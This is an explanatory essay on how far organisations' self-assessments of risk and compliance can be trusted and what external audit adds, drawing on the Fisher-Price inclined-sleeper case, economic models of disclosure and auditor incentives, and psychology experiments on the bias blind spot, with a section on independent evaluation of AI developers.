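# How reliably organisations assess their own incentives and risks, and what external audit adds

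## What self-assessment and external audit are, and how either can be tested

Self-assessment is an organisation's own judgement of its motives, its risks or its compliance with a standard. Banks estimate how much they could lose, factories measure their own emissions, aircraft makers sign off parts of their own designs, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their own models for dangerous abilities. All of them have a conflict of interest, because they owe an impartial judgement but gain from one particular answer. In an external audit, an outside body examines an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Economists, psychologists, accountants and safety engineers have asked how far outsiders can rely on self-assessments, and how much an outside examiner improves them.

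### A company judges its own product

In 2008 a designer at Fisher-Price, the American toy and baby goods maker owned by Mattel, proposed a bassinet that would hold a sleeping infant at a thirty-degree angle. Paediatricians at the time told parents to lay babies flat on their backs on a firm surface. The company had to decide whether the bassinet was safe enough to sell, and it would earn money from the product only if it decided that it was.

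*Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report for the chairwoman of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, reconstructs the decision from internal documents and interviews. Fisher-Price had a Safety Committee of about eight people, none with medical expertise. In three hazard reviews of the Rock 'n Play Sleeper between August 2008 and February 2009, the committee asked for research on how the infant would lie. On an October 2008 form, it marked the product "unacceptable" until that question was settled. The company completed no research on the angle at which the infant would lie. It consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, and had 62 infants try the product at home. In October 2009 it put the sleeper on sale for overnight use.

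Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million of the sleepers over ten years and took in at least $200 million. The committee staff counted more than 50 infant deaths in the sleeper. CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper* reported a count of more than 30 by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods. In February 2018 the company told the CPSC that it knew of 14 deaths and denied that the product had caused or contributed to any of them. It recalled the sleeper in April 2019, within days of learning that the magazine Consumer Reports was about to publish data on the deaths.

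The committee's staff were arguing for a stronger law, and they picked a case that had ended badly. The case is good evidence of how a self-assessment can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Three things to assess and three ways to fail

Fisher-Price was judging both whether its Rock 'n Play sleeper endangered infants and whether it complied with the applicable standards. A firm can be right about its compliance and still learn almost nothing about its risks, though people often treat the two judgements as one. When a paediatrician wrote in 2013 that the product was unsafe, the company answered that it "complies with all applicable standards", which may well have been true. The mandatory bassinet standard in force at the launch did not address the sleeper's angle, and the CPSC later left inclined sleepers out of a stricter version after Fisher-Price had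 objected to it. In 2015 a committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer issued a voluntary standard that allowed angles of up to thirty degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play.

The remaining judgement was about why Fisher-Price kept the word "Sleeper" in the United States. In a company study of 327 expectant mothers, those new to the product were markedly keener to buy it as a "Sleeper" than as a "Soother". Managers may have kept the word because they thought the product was good for sleep or because it helped sell the product, and they probably could not have said with confidence how much each reason mattered.

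A self-assessment can fail because the organisation does not see the problem. Psychologists use "self-serving bias" for an unintended tendency to favour conclusions that benefit oneself or the party one serves, and "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired the Safety Committee, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that the company had drawn on its experience with car seats and other children's products "to feel comfortable with the angle". If she was sincere, and nothing in her interview rules that out, she missed the problem while exercising what seemed to her to be ordinary professional judgement.

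Self-assessment can also fail because people see a problem and do not report it. Misreporting means stating a risk or result that differs from what one knows or believes, and silence can mislead as much as a false statement. Fisher-Price received its first report of a death in December 2012 and did not warn parents. The documents do not establish whether anyone there privately blamed the product.

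Sometimes nobody in an organisation measures the risk. Consumer Reports' *While They Were Sleeping* gives an example about infant safety from sworn testimony in a lawsuit. The designer said that researching medical conditions was the safety team's job. An engineer on that team said it was not his responsibility and named Pilarz, who had not researched the matter either. None of them needed to be biased about the evidence or hide it, because it did not exist.

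Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Fines for lying don't deter people who believe what they say; they need a second judge with no stake in the answer, or a measurement that leaves less room for judgement. Where people know about a problem and keep silent, more expertise adds little, but access to internal records, protection for employees who speak, and penalties for concealment help. Where nobody has measured the risk, an examiner who reads the files will find nothing wrong, so someone has to require the test or carry it out. A duty to report can even discourage measurement. US law requires a manufacturer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about information it *has obtained* that points to a dangerous defect, so a firm that never runs the study has less to report.

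### Kinds of outside check

People use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, especially in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit therefore requires a claim or standard to check against, which an evaluation does not. Third-party evaluation is testing by a body that neither made nor bought the product.

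Older industries use further terms. ISO/IEC (2020), the international vocabulary for "conformity assessment", uses that term to cover testing, inspection and certification. An inspector examines a particular thing, such as a boiler or a kitchen, and judges whether it meets requirements on the day. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a brewery boiler that exploded in 1865, after which more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure such boilers. A certifier also issues a formal statement that buyers can rely on, saying that a product or process meets the requirements.

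Government supervision differs from all of these in its legal force, since a supervisor can demand documents, forbid a sale or impose a penalty. These powers vary widely, and the CPSC had no power to review the Rock 'n Play before its launch. Disclosure is the weakest arrangement. The organisation publishes information about itself and leaves readers to judge it, often without anyone checking whether it is true.

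Whether a check is called self-assessment or external audit reveals less about its worth than the answers to five questions: who chooses the examiner, who pays, what the examiner may see, who controls publication, and what follows from a bad finding. Two outside examinations of the Rock 'n Play show how much those answers can matter. In 2018 Fisher-Price hired a consulting firm, Exponent, whose analysts compared death rates and concluded that the sleeper was less dangerous than cribs and bassinets. The CPSC was unconvinced and contracted with Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Mannen (2019) reviewed the incident reports, examined the products and tested infants in them. According to the CPSC, she found that none of the inclined sleepers she tested were safe.

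Both examiners were external. The company chose and paid one (a client-pays arrangement), and the regulator chose the other and paid $248,000 for the study. Auditor independence means having no financial, personal or contractual ties that reward a favourable finding, and it is a matter of degree. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, sets a minimum standard for AI. The company being examined should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on the findings. The company may still pay the evaluator under these conditions. Koivula and Tlaie think the dependence goes deeper, because many assessors are small organisations for which a single client can matter a great deal.

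Access limits what even a wholly independent examiner can find. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of AI models could only send a model questions and read its replies. OpenAI has since brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are meant to work inside the company with access close to an employee's. However, a researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

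Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act bars the CPSC from publicly releasing what a manufacturer has reported to it, unless the manufacturer consents or the agency meets one of a few narrow conditions. In May 2018, three months after Fisher-Price told the agency of 14 deaths, the agency warned parents about inclined sleepers without naming the company or the product.

Two foreign regulators' dealings with Fisher-Price show how the consequences differ when a finding is binding. Australian officials told the company in 2010 that infants should not be left in inclined sleep products without constant supervision, and recommended that it change the packaging and promotion. Fisher-Price kept selling there for another year. Health Canada refused to let the company market the product as a sleeper, and Fisher-Price withdrew from the Canadian market in 2011. The Canadian finding was no better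 supported than the Australian one, but it was binding. In the United States, the binding step came last, when the CPSC issued a rule banning infant inclined sleep products on June 2, 2021, according to a letter to the agency from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022).

### The reference measure

Exponent's analysts and Mannen disagreed, and we can't determine who was right from who paid them. We need a reference measure, an independent measurement or later outcome against which to check a self-assessment or an audit. Without one, a reader can see only whether two judgements agree. A company and its auditor may agree because both relied on the same faulty data, and when they disagree, the auditor may be wrong.

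Exponent's comparison shows how the trouble can hide in a denominator. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of products in use. CPSC officials objected that the analysis had estimated the number of cribs from certain sales figures, although families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand. If three cribs are in use for every one in the count, the calculation makes cribs look three times as deadly as they are, and the sleeper looks safe beside them. (The factor of three is only an illustration. The officials said "greatly underestimated" and gave no number.)

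Mannen's team instead measured the infants' muscle activity and blood oxygen. In the journal version of the study, *Infant Inclined Sleep Product Safety*, Wang, Siddicky and colleagues (2021) reported that abdominal muscle activity nearly doubled when infants lay face down in an inclined sleeper, compared with a flat crib mattress. An infant who rolls over may therefore tire sooner and suffocate. This evidence of how the sleeper could cause deaths undercuts the company's claim that nothing linked the product to them, but it doesn't give a death rate, so it doesn't test Exponent's figure.

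Some measurements that look like references are too weak to serve as one, such as Fisher-Price's home trial of 62 infants. If each infant has the same chance *p* of a fatal accident during the trial, the chance of no deaths is (1 − *p*)^62, which stays above 5 per cent for every *p* up to about 4.7 per cent. By the usual statistical convention, a trial without a death therefore rules out only risks above roughly one death in twenty infants. The staff's count of deaths works out at about one for every 94,000 sleepers sold. At that rate, a trial of 62 infants had about a one in 1,500 chance of recording a death. The actual chance was lower, because parents reported back the next day, while families who bought the sleeper used it for far longer.

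Outcomes are also an imperfect standard for judging an assessment. Counts of infant deaths in the Rock 'n Play differ, and the product did not cause every death. One accident does not refute an estimate that accidents are rare, so checking a stated probability takes many cases. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the outcome can't show that the warning was right. Researchers therefore often prefer a reference they can create, such as a laboratory task with a known answer or a backcheck, which is an unannounced repeat measurement that tests whether an auditor's reading was true.

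The types of evidence differ in the quality of their reference measures and in what else they can establish. Economic theorists can derive what a party with given interests would report and whom it would hire, but not how strong those interests are in a real firm. Laboratory experimenters know the right answer and can assign the incentive at random, so they can identify the cause of a bias, though mostly in individuals playing for small sums. Records that compare self-reports with outcomes show the size of the error in real organisations. Some of the best come from banks, which use internal risk models, statistical models of their own losses, to set the capital they must hold. Anyone with the data can compare the models' forecasts with the losses that followed. Such records seldom show whether an error was honest. Field experiments on auditing, in which researchers change the rules for some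 firms but not others, give the strongest evidence that a reform worked, though only in one industry and one place. Studies of client-pays markets cover many firms over many years, but clients and examiners choose each other, so it is hard to separate cause from selection. Accident and fraud inquiries uncover memos and motives that no dataset holds, but because they follow disasters, they miss the organisations that judged just as badly and were lucky. The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence about AI but also the most limited, and the developers wrote much of it themselves.

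### Why the question presses on AI developers

An AI developer today is in much the same position as Fisher-Price in 2009. It typically publishes a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear, tests its own models against that framework, and reports the results in a system card it also writes. OpenAI describes the independent evaluations it commissions as a supplement to those it conducts under its own framework. "They kind of write their own rules," Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage now runs an institute that campaigns for external audits, so he is not a neutral source, but his description still largely holds in the United States. In late September 2026, six companies promised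 the White House that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the promise was voluntary and that evaluators had no uniform set of rules to work from.

All three failures have plausible counterparts here. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build, and that commercial deadlines pressure safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a release early. California's attorney general went further in a November 2026 lawsuit, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, and alleged that OpenAI had an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. This allegation about motive has not been proven.

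Reference measures are also harder to find for AI than they were for a bassinet. Mannen could put an infant in the sleeper and measure its blood oxygen, and the CPSC could count deaths. There is no record of outcomes against which to check forecasts of the gravest harms that AI developers try to rule out. Test results may also not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings in which evaluators test a model.

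## What economic theory predicts about self-reports and paid auditors

One economic argument for trusting what a firm publishes about itself, even when the firm has a conflict of interest, is that an audience can learn from what the firm leaves out.

### When silence gives a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes, but whatever he says must be true. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, the seller would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the full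 count.

The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose ten manufacturers' products fail at rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per thousand, and each firm knows its own rate. If buyers assume that a silent firm has the average rate of 5.5, the five firms with lower rates gain by publishing them. The silent firms then average 8, so the firms at 6 and 7 publish too. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, because it has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

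Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The salesman has data x about a product of quality θ and makes a report r(x), which may be vague but never false. He could always show everything, so he sends a vaguer report only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high:

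E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

However, a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides of the inequality have the same mean across all the data the salesman might have. Since one side never exceeds the other, they must be equal. The salesman therefore gains nothing by being vague, and in equilibrium he hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

If this held everywhere, legislators would only need to ban lying, not compel disclosure, and auditors would only have to confirm what firms had volunteered.

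Most statements about risk are harder to verify than a count of apples, which buyers can check by opening the box. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The doctor could describe his contribution to the study of ulcers in detail, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand the explanation.

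Limited attention also weakens the argument. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, and showed that in one equilibrium the salesman reports the k most favourable. An alert buyer allows for this selection by assuming that the unreported pieces are no better than the worst one she has seen, but she still learns less than she would from all N.

According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unravelling also stops when the audience does not know whether the speaker is informed. Suppose half of all products are dangerous, half of all firms have tested theirs, and the firms that tested publish only good results. Two in three silent firms then have a dangerous product. Silence should worry a buyer, but a firm that knows its product is dangerous still looks better than it should, because buyers cannot distinguish it from firms that never ran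 the test. Parents had little way of knowing that Fisher-Price had not researched the angle of its sleeper, and those who bought it evidently did not take the lack of a published study as an admission that the sleeper was dangerous.

When buyers cannot verify quality, Grossman proposed that sellers offer a warranty against something buyers can observe. A machine might be worth 100 to its owner when it works and 40 when it breaks down. If the seller promises to pay 60 after a breakdown, the buyer is equally well off either way and does not need to know how reliable the machine is. The promise costs a seller of unreliable machines more, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less. Legal liability could do the same for safety, but only if victims can trace the harm to the product and the firm can afford to pay.

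### Claims that nobody can check

If a firm can say anything without penalty, a risky firm can claim to be safe instead of staying silent, so outsiders can no longer infer risk from silence. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation, which economists call cheap talk. In the model, the better-informed party reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, its reports carry more information when the two sides have more similar goals.

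A standard textbook case shows why the reports become coarse. A firm knows its own safety score, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The regulator wants to treat the firm according to its true score, while the firm wants to be treated as if its score were ten points higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the treatment it wants and the treatment the firm gets. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the firm would add ten points. The regulator would then subtract ten, and the firm would add more.

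In this case at most two reports can carry information, "below 30" and "above 30". The regulator treats them as scores of 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A firm at exactly 30 wants to be treated as a 40. Both scores are 25 points from 40, so it has no preference between the reports. Firms below 30 prefer the lower report and firms above 30 prefer the higher one, so both reports are honest. If the firm wanted only one extra point, up to seven different reports could carry information. If it wanted 25 or more, no report would. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that full honesty is possible when interests coincide, and that talk is worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss.

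A firm whose interests differ moderately from the regulator's may therefore be believable when it calls a product "low risk" but not when it gives a precise figure. In this model the firm never deceives the regulator, because she knows exactly how far their interests differ and corrects for it, whereas real regulators have to guess the size of the difference.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. Most risk reports probably fall in between, since a false statement can harm the firm if anyone finds out. An external audit moves a report towards the verifiable end if the audience can trust the auditor.

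### Organisations that deceive themselves

In most of these models, the firm knows the truth about itself. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models what happens when its members would rather not know. Colleagues work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects. Each can accept bad news, or ignore it and stay hopeful. Staying hopeful feels better for a while, but it leads people to put effort into a project they should have given up.

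Whether denial spreads depends on how one person's over-optimism affects their colleagues. Bank employees who keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession still make some money for the bank. This makes the bank's situation less bad, so their colleagues can face it more easily and denial limits itself. If employees instead keep buying risky securities as the market turns, they deepen the losses that a realist would have to admit. Realism then becomes more painful and denial spreads, which Bénabou calls Mutually Assured Delusion.

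He derives a condition under which the same group, given the same bad news, can settle into either collective realism or collective denial:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

Here q is the chance of good news, θ_H and θ_L are the value of effort after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the weight of colleagues' efforts in each person's payoff. The left side is the strength of the incentive for wishful thinking regardless of what others do, and the right side is the harm caused by others' delusions. In an invented example, effort is worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad, and the chance of good news is 80 per cent, so the left side is 0.2 × 15 = 3. If colleagues' efforts have a weight of 0.8, the right side is 4, and both outcomes are possible for people who place a moderate value on hope. If the weight is 0.4, the right side is 2, and there is a single equilibrium.

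Bénabou expects delusion to be most likely in enterprises with new and complex technologies that usually succeed but occasionally end in disaster. The risk is greater when staff cannot easily leave because their skills, pensions or reputations depend on the firm. Subordinates will tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than subordinates' decisions affect leaders.

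Bénabou's evidence about organisations comes mostly from case studies and official inquiries, and he notes that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking at the level of a whole firm. Some of the evidence is still persuasive. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point. Bénabou also cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securitisation business were more likely than outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, which suggests that they did not privately expect a crash.

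Organisations in this state produce self-assessments that are sincere but wrong. An outsider with no stake in the project has no hopes for it to protect, but an auditor who depends on the firm for fees shares some of the staff's reasons for not looking closely. The model also explains why an organisation might want to protect dissenters in advance, even though everyone will want to ignore them once bad news arrives.

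### How a bank picks its risk model

Bank regulation gives banks a financial reason to report low risk. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Under the international Basel rules, a bank may need less capital if its internal model estimates lower risk, so it can lend more. With €4 billion of capital, for example, a bank can lend €50 billion if the requirement is 8 per cent and €80 billion if it is 5 per cent.

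In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard (2015) treats a bank's choice of risk model as strategic. The bank knows which model is correct but may report a more optimistic one. It then bears the costs of persuading its supervisor and may make some worse decisions itself, so it chooses the degree of optimism that maximises profit after these costs. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem, to distinguish it from honest modelling error.

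One remedy is to penalise a bank when its losses were unlikely under the model it reported. The Basel rules have used such penalties since 1996 for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets. They work poorly when models differ only in the odds they give for extreme losses. Suppose two models give the same odds for ordinary losses, but one puts the chance of losing a tenth of all loans in a year at 1 in 1,000 and the other puts it at 1 in 50. Ordinary years provide no evidence about which is right. When the extreme loss comes, it wipes out a bank that chose the optimistic model and held 5 per cent capital, so the bank cannot pay a penalty.

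Colliard suggests that the regulator could get round this by demanding enough capital that the bank survives to pay the penalty, by leaving more profit to banks that report cautious models, or by promising to rescue only those banks. If penalties are unavailable, capital requirements should respond less to the risk that banks report. This makes the requirements less accurate but gives banks less reason to misreport.

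A leverage ratio, which sets a minimum level of capital regardless of a bank's own risk model, can encourage some banks to understate their risk. The minimum binds the safest banks, which then lend less, so interest rates rise. Higher rates give riskier banks, which the minimum does not bind, more to gain from an optimistic model. Colliard finds this only when several banks lend to the same pool of borrowers. With a single bank, the ratio always reduces misreporting, although it can still do more harm than good.

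A bank's bad forecast could be a mistake or a strategic choice, and the forecast alone does not show which. In August 2007, Colliard notes, Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that its models implied should happen once every 10^135 years. Researchers can test the two explanations by checking whether banks' optimism depends on what they gain from it. It should not if banks are mistaken, but if they choose models strategically, optimism should increase when capital is low, demand for loans is strong or supervisors are easy to persuade.

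Supervisors have incentives too. In the later, published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, the supervisor can audit banks' risk models, and makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk to save on audits. If a national supervisor prefers different capital ratios from those international authorities have set, its best policy is to tolerate biased models.

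### What an auditor gains by keeping quiet

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This probability is the chance of finding a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. An auditor who finds 90 per cent of breaches but reports only a third of those therefore scores 30 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent scored by a less skilled auditor who finds half and reports them all.

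Skill and effort mostly determine the chance of finding a breach. The chance of reporting it depends on what the auditor stands to lose. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an auditor who has found a breach reports it if

d × L > k × R.

Suppose a client's future fees (R) are worth 5 million to the auditor, and the chance that the client dismisses the auditor after a bad report (k) is 0.6. Reporting then has an expected cost of 3 million. If the chance that someone exposes the auditor's silence (d) is 0.05 and the resulting loss (L) is 40 million, silence has an expected cost of 2 million. The auditor therefore expects to lose less by staying silent, even though exposure would cost eight times the value of the client's future fees.

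Raising d to 0.2 lifts the expected cost of silence to 8 million, and the auditor reports. Any d above 0.075 would be enough. Alternatively, a regulator can assign auditors to clients, so that a client cannot dismiss one who brings bad news. That sets k to zero, and then even the original expected cost of 2 million makes reporting worthwhile. In an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed both d and k at once.

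Assigning auditors removes their reason to hide a breach but gives them no reason to look for one. An auditor who is paid the same fee for a careless visit may find little to report. Backchecks help because they can expose negligence as well as deliberate concealment.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by hiding a breach for one of them, in reply to critics who argue that an auditor paid by its clients cannot be independent. The reasoning about reputation applies to sellers in general. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that sellers keep quality high when they expect future prices above their costs, because they want to keep those profits. Rasmusen (1989) summarises their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*.

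The inequality can show how large an audit firm would have to be. Let it have n clients, each worth R in future fees, and let exposure cost it a share s of the fees from the others. Then L = s × (n − 1) × R. The fee R appears on both sides and cancels, so the firm reports if

d × s × (n − 1) > k.

A firm with 17 clients would lose the 40 million in the example if exposure drove away half the business from its other clients. With d still at 0.05 and k at 0.6, the firm would need at least 26 clients for reporting to be in its financial interest.

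DeAngelo's reply is weaker when one client is much larger than the rest, or when exposure is so unlikely that even a great reputation is hardly at risk. It is also weaker when the partner in charge of an audit owes much of his income to one client but would bear only a small part of the firm's loss if the truth came out. He may then gain from staying silent even when silence is a very bad choice for the firm.

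### Shopping for a favourable opinion

An organisation can get a favourable assessment without dismissing its examiner if it can consult several and publish only the opinion it likes. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this for the agencies that rate the risk of bonds and other securities. In the model, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, agencies are tempted to understate risk to win business, and some investors take ratings at face value. More competition between agencies can make the market work less well, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors trust ratings and failures that could damage an agency's reputation are rarer.

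Shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a bad security, and their errors are independent. An issuer with a bad security then has a 20 per cent chance of a pass if it asks one agency, a 49 per cent chance of at least one pass if it asks three, and a 67 per cent chance if it asks five. An alert investor who knew that the issuer had asked five agencies would discount the single rating she saw, as Milgrom's buyer does, but usually she doesn't know how many it asked. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the audience cannot verify how much data the seller holds, but did not explore it.

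Bolton and his co-authors suggest making issuers pay before they learn the rating, and publishing every rating an agency produces. An agency would then earn its fee whatever it found, though it might still hope for the issuer's next contract. Other researchers have measured how far real agencies have inflated ratings.

### What the models leave out

The figures in the worked examples are invented because people outside a firm usually don't know the real ones. An auditor may not know them either. He can only guess the chance that someone will expose him, and he may never do the calculation. Most of these models also treat a firm as having one set of interests, which hides the difference between a partner's loss and his firm's.

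A more serious omission is unconscious bias. In the worked inequality, the auditor has already found a breach and is deciding whether to report it. Real auditors often have to judge whether an ambiguous entry is a breach at all. If the wish to keep a client tilts that judgement, as experiments by psychologists suggest it can, the auditor never weighs d × L against k × R, because she sees nothing to report. Bénabou's model comes closer, since the colleagues in it may ignore bad news without consciously choosing to. Even so, their denial weakens when mistakes have worse consequences for them, as it would if they were choosing deliberately.

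Raising d or L may therefore have little effect on an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are sound. Making her income independent of her findings could help whether or not she knows of a breach, because it removes her incentive to lie and to favour the client unconsciously.

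## Experiments and surveys on judging one's own bias

An auditor can correct only for a bias that she notices. Psychologists have tested how well people notice their own.

### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated how strongly they showed each tendency themselves, and how strongly the average American did, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

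Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The members of a class can't on average be less biased than the average member of that class, so at least some of them were wrong about themselves or about the others.

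However, these students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job will take, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. People notice these failings, either at the time or when the deadline passes. Pronin and her co-authors therefore suggested that the blind spot mainly covers faults that people can't observe in themselves.

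Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. The travellers' claims to be less biased than others correlated more strongly with how bad a bias looks (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice in oneself (0.42), though the biases that are hardest to notice also tend to reflect worst on a person. Vanity probably explains part of why people rate themselves as less biased than others, and Pronin and colleagues accept that it works together with the difficulty of noticing one's own biases.

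In one study, telling people about a bias did little to make them admit to it. Of 91 students who compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and estimated how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, 24 per cent said they had rated themselves too generously, 63 per cent stood by their ratings, and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. Some students in the last two groups were no doubt right, since many students are above average, but these groups made up two thirds of everyone in the study.

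In one experiment, 20 pairs of strangers took a sham test of "social intelligence". The experimenter randomly gave one member of each pair a good score and the other a bad one. In 15 pairs, the person with the good score thought the test more valid than their partner did. On a seven-point scale, the members of these pairs rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion of the test at 4.30 on average, and its influence on their own at 3.57. Nearly all of this difference came from the people with good scores, who thought the scores had influenced their partner's criticism of the test much more than their own praise.

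### Why looking inward does not help

The usual explanation is that people use different evidence to judge themselves and others. A manager who wonders whether she was biased recalls her intentions and reasoning, finds a sincere effort to be fair, and concludes that she was fair. She cannot examine a colleague's thoughts in the same way, so she judges him by what he did. If a bias works outside her awareness, she will not find it by examining her own thoughts, however strong it is. Psychologists call this misplaced trust in self-examination the introspection illusion. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) describes two other proposed causes. People tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so that anyone who disagrees must be biased, and they like to think of themselves as rational.

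If the introspection account is right, an organisation learns little by asking its staff whether commercial pressure affected their judgement, because biased and unbiased staff may both answer "no" in good faith.

The original samples were small, so Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the main survey with 45 students in Hong Kong and two groups of Americans recruited online, of 303 and 621 people. They divided the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others by the standard deviation of that gap, which gives a measure known as *d*. Across the three samples *d* was 1.00 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), compared with 0.86 (0.43 to 1.28) in the original. If the gaps follow a normal curve, a *d* of 1 means that about 84 per cent of people rate themselves as less biased than others.

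Unlike the original participants, people in the larger samples also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, such as procrastination (*d* = 0.34). The gap was still wider for biases, as the introspection account predicts, but the result suggests that self-flattery plays a larger part than Pronin and her co-authors had allowed. Awareness of the bias again made little difference. After reading about the tendency to rate oneself above average, 82 per cent of the largest sample denied that their own ratings had been too favourable.

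Dana and Loewenstein (2003), whom Chandrashekar and colleagues cite, wrote that doctors consider themselves immune to gifts from drug company representatives but think that gifts strongly affect their peers. Both beliefs can't be true of the profession as a whole, because doctors are one another's peers. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite several studies in which gifts and sponsorship influenced doctors, so doctors are probably wrong to think themselves immune.

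Accountants have made similar claims. In 2000, Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of their American professional institute, told the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may have been sincere, but that would be poor evidence that he was right.

### Professional auditors with an imaginary client

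Surveys like these show that people rate themselves and others differently, but without a reference measure they cannot show how biased any respondent was. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied the judgements themselves in three experiments, the first with professionals.

Researchers recruited 139 auditors, with an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle, such as when a company may count revenue as earned, and judged whether the company's treatment complied with the rules and what the right treatment would be. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The rest imagined working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company. Nine auditors later withdrew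 their answers.

Auditors working for the company approved an average of 29 per cent of the five accounting treatments, or about one and a half, while those working for the investor approved 21 per cent, or about one. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred.

The company's auditors also valued the disputed items more favourably, but this difference was not statistically significant. (The article gives a p-value of 0.081. The test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.046, just inside the usual threshold, but the group averages fit the higher value better.)

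Nobody knew the right answers to these problems, so the experiment can't show which group was biased. An investor who is about to buy may welcome a sceptical reading of the accounts, so some of the gap could have come from bias in the group working for the investor. The result does show that the employer influenced the judgement, which is troubling because an auditor's verdict should not depend on who asked for it.

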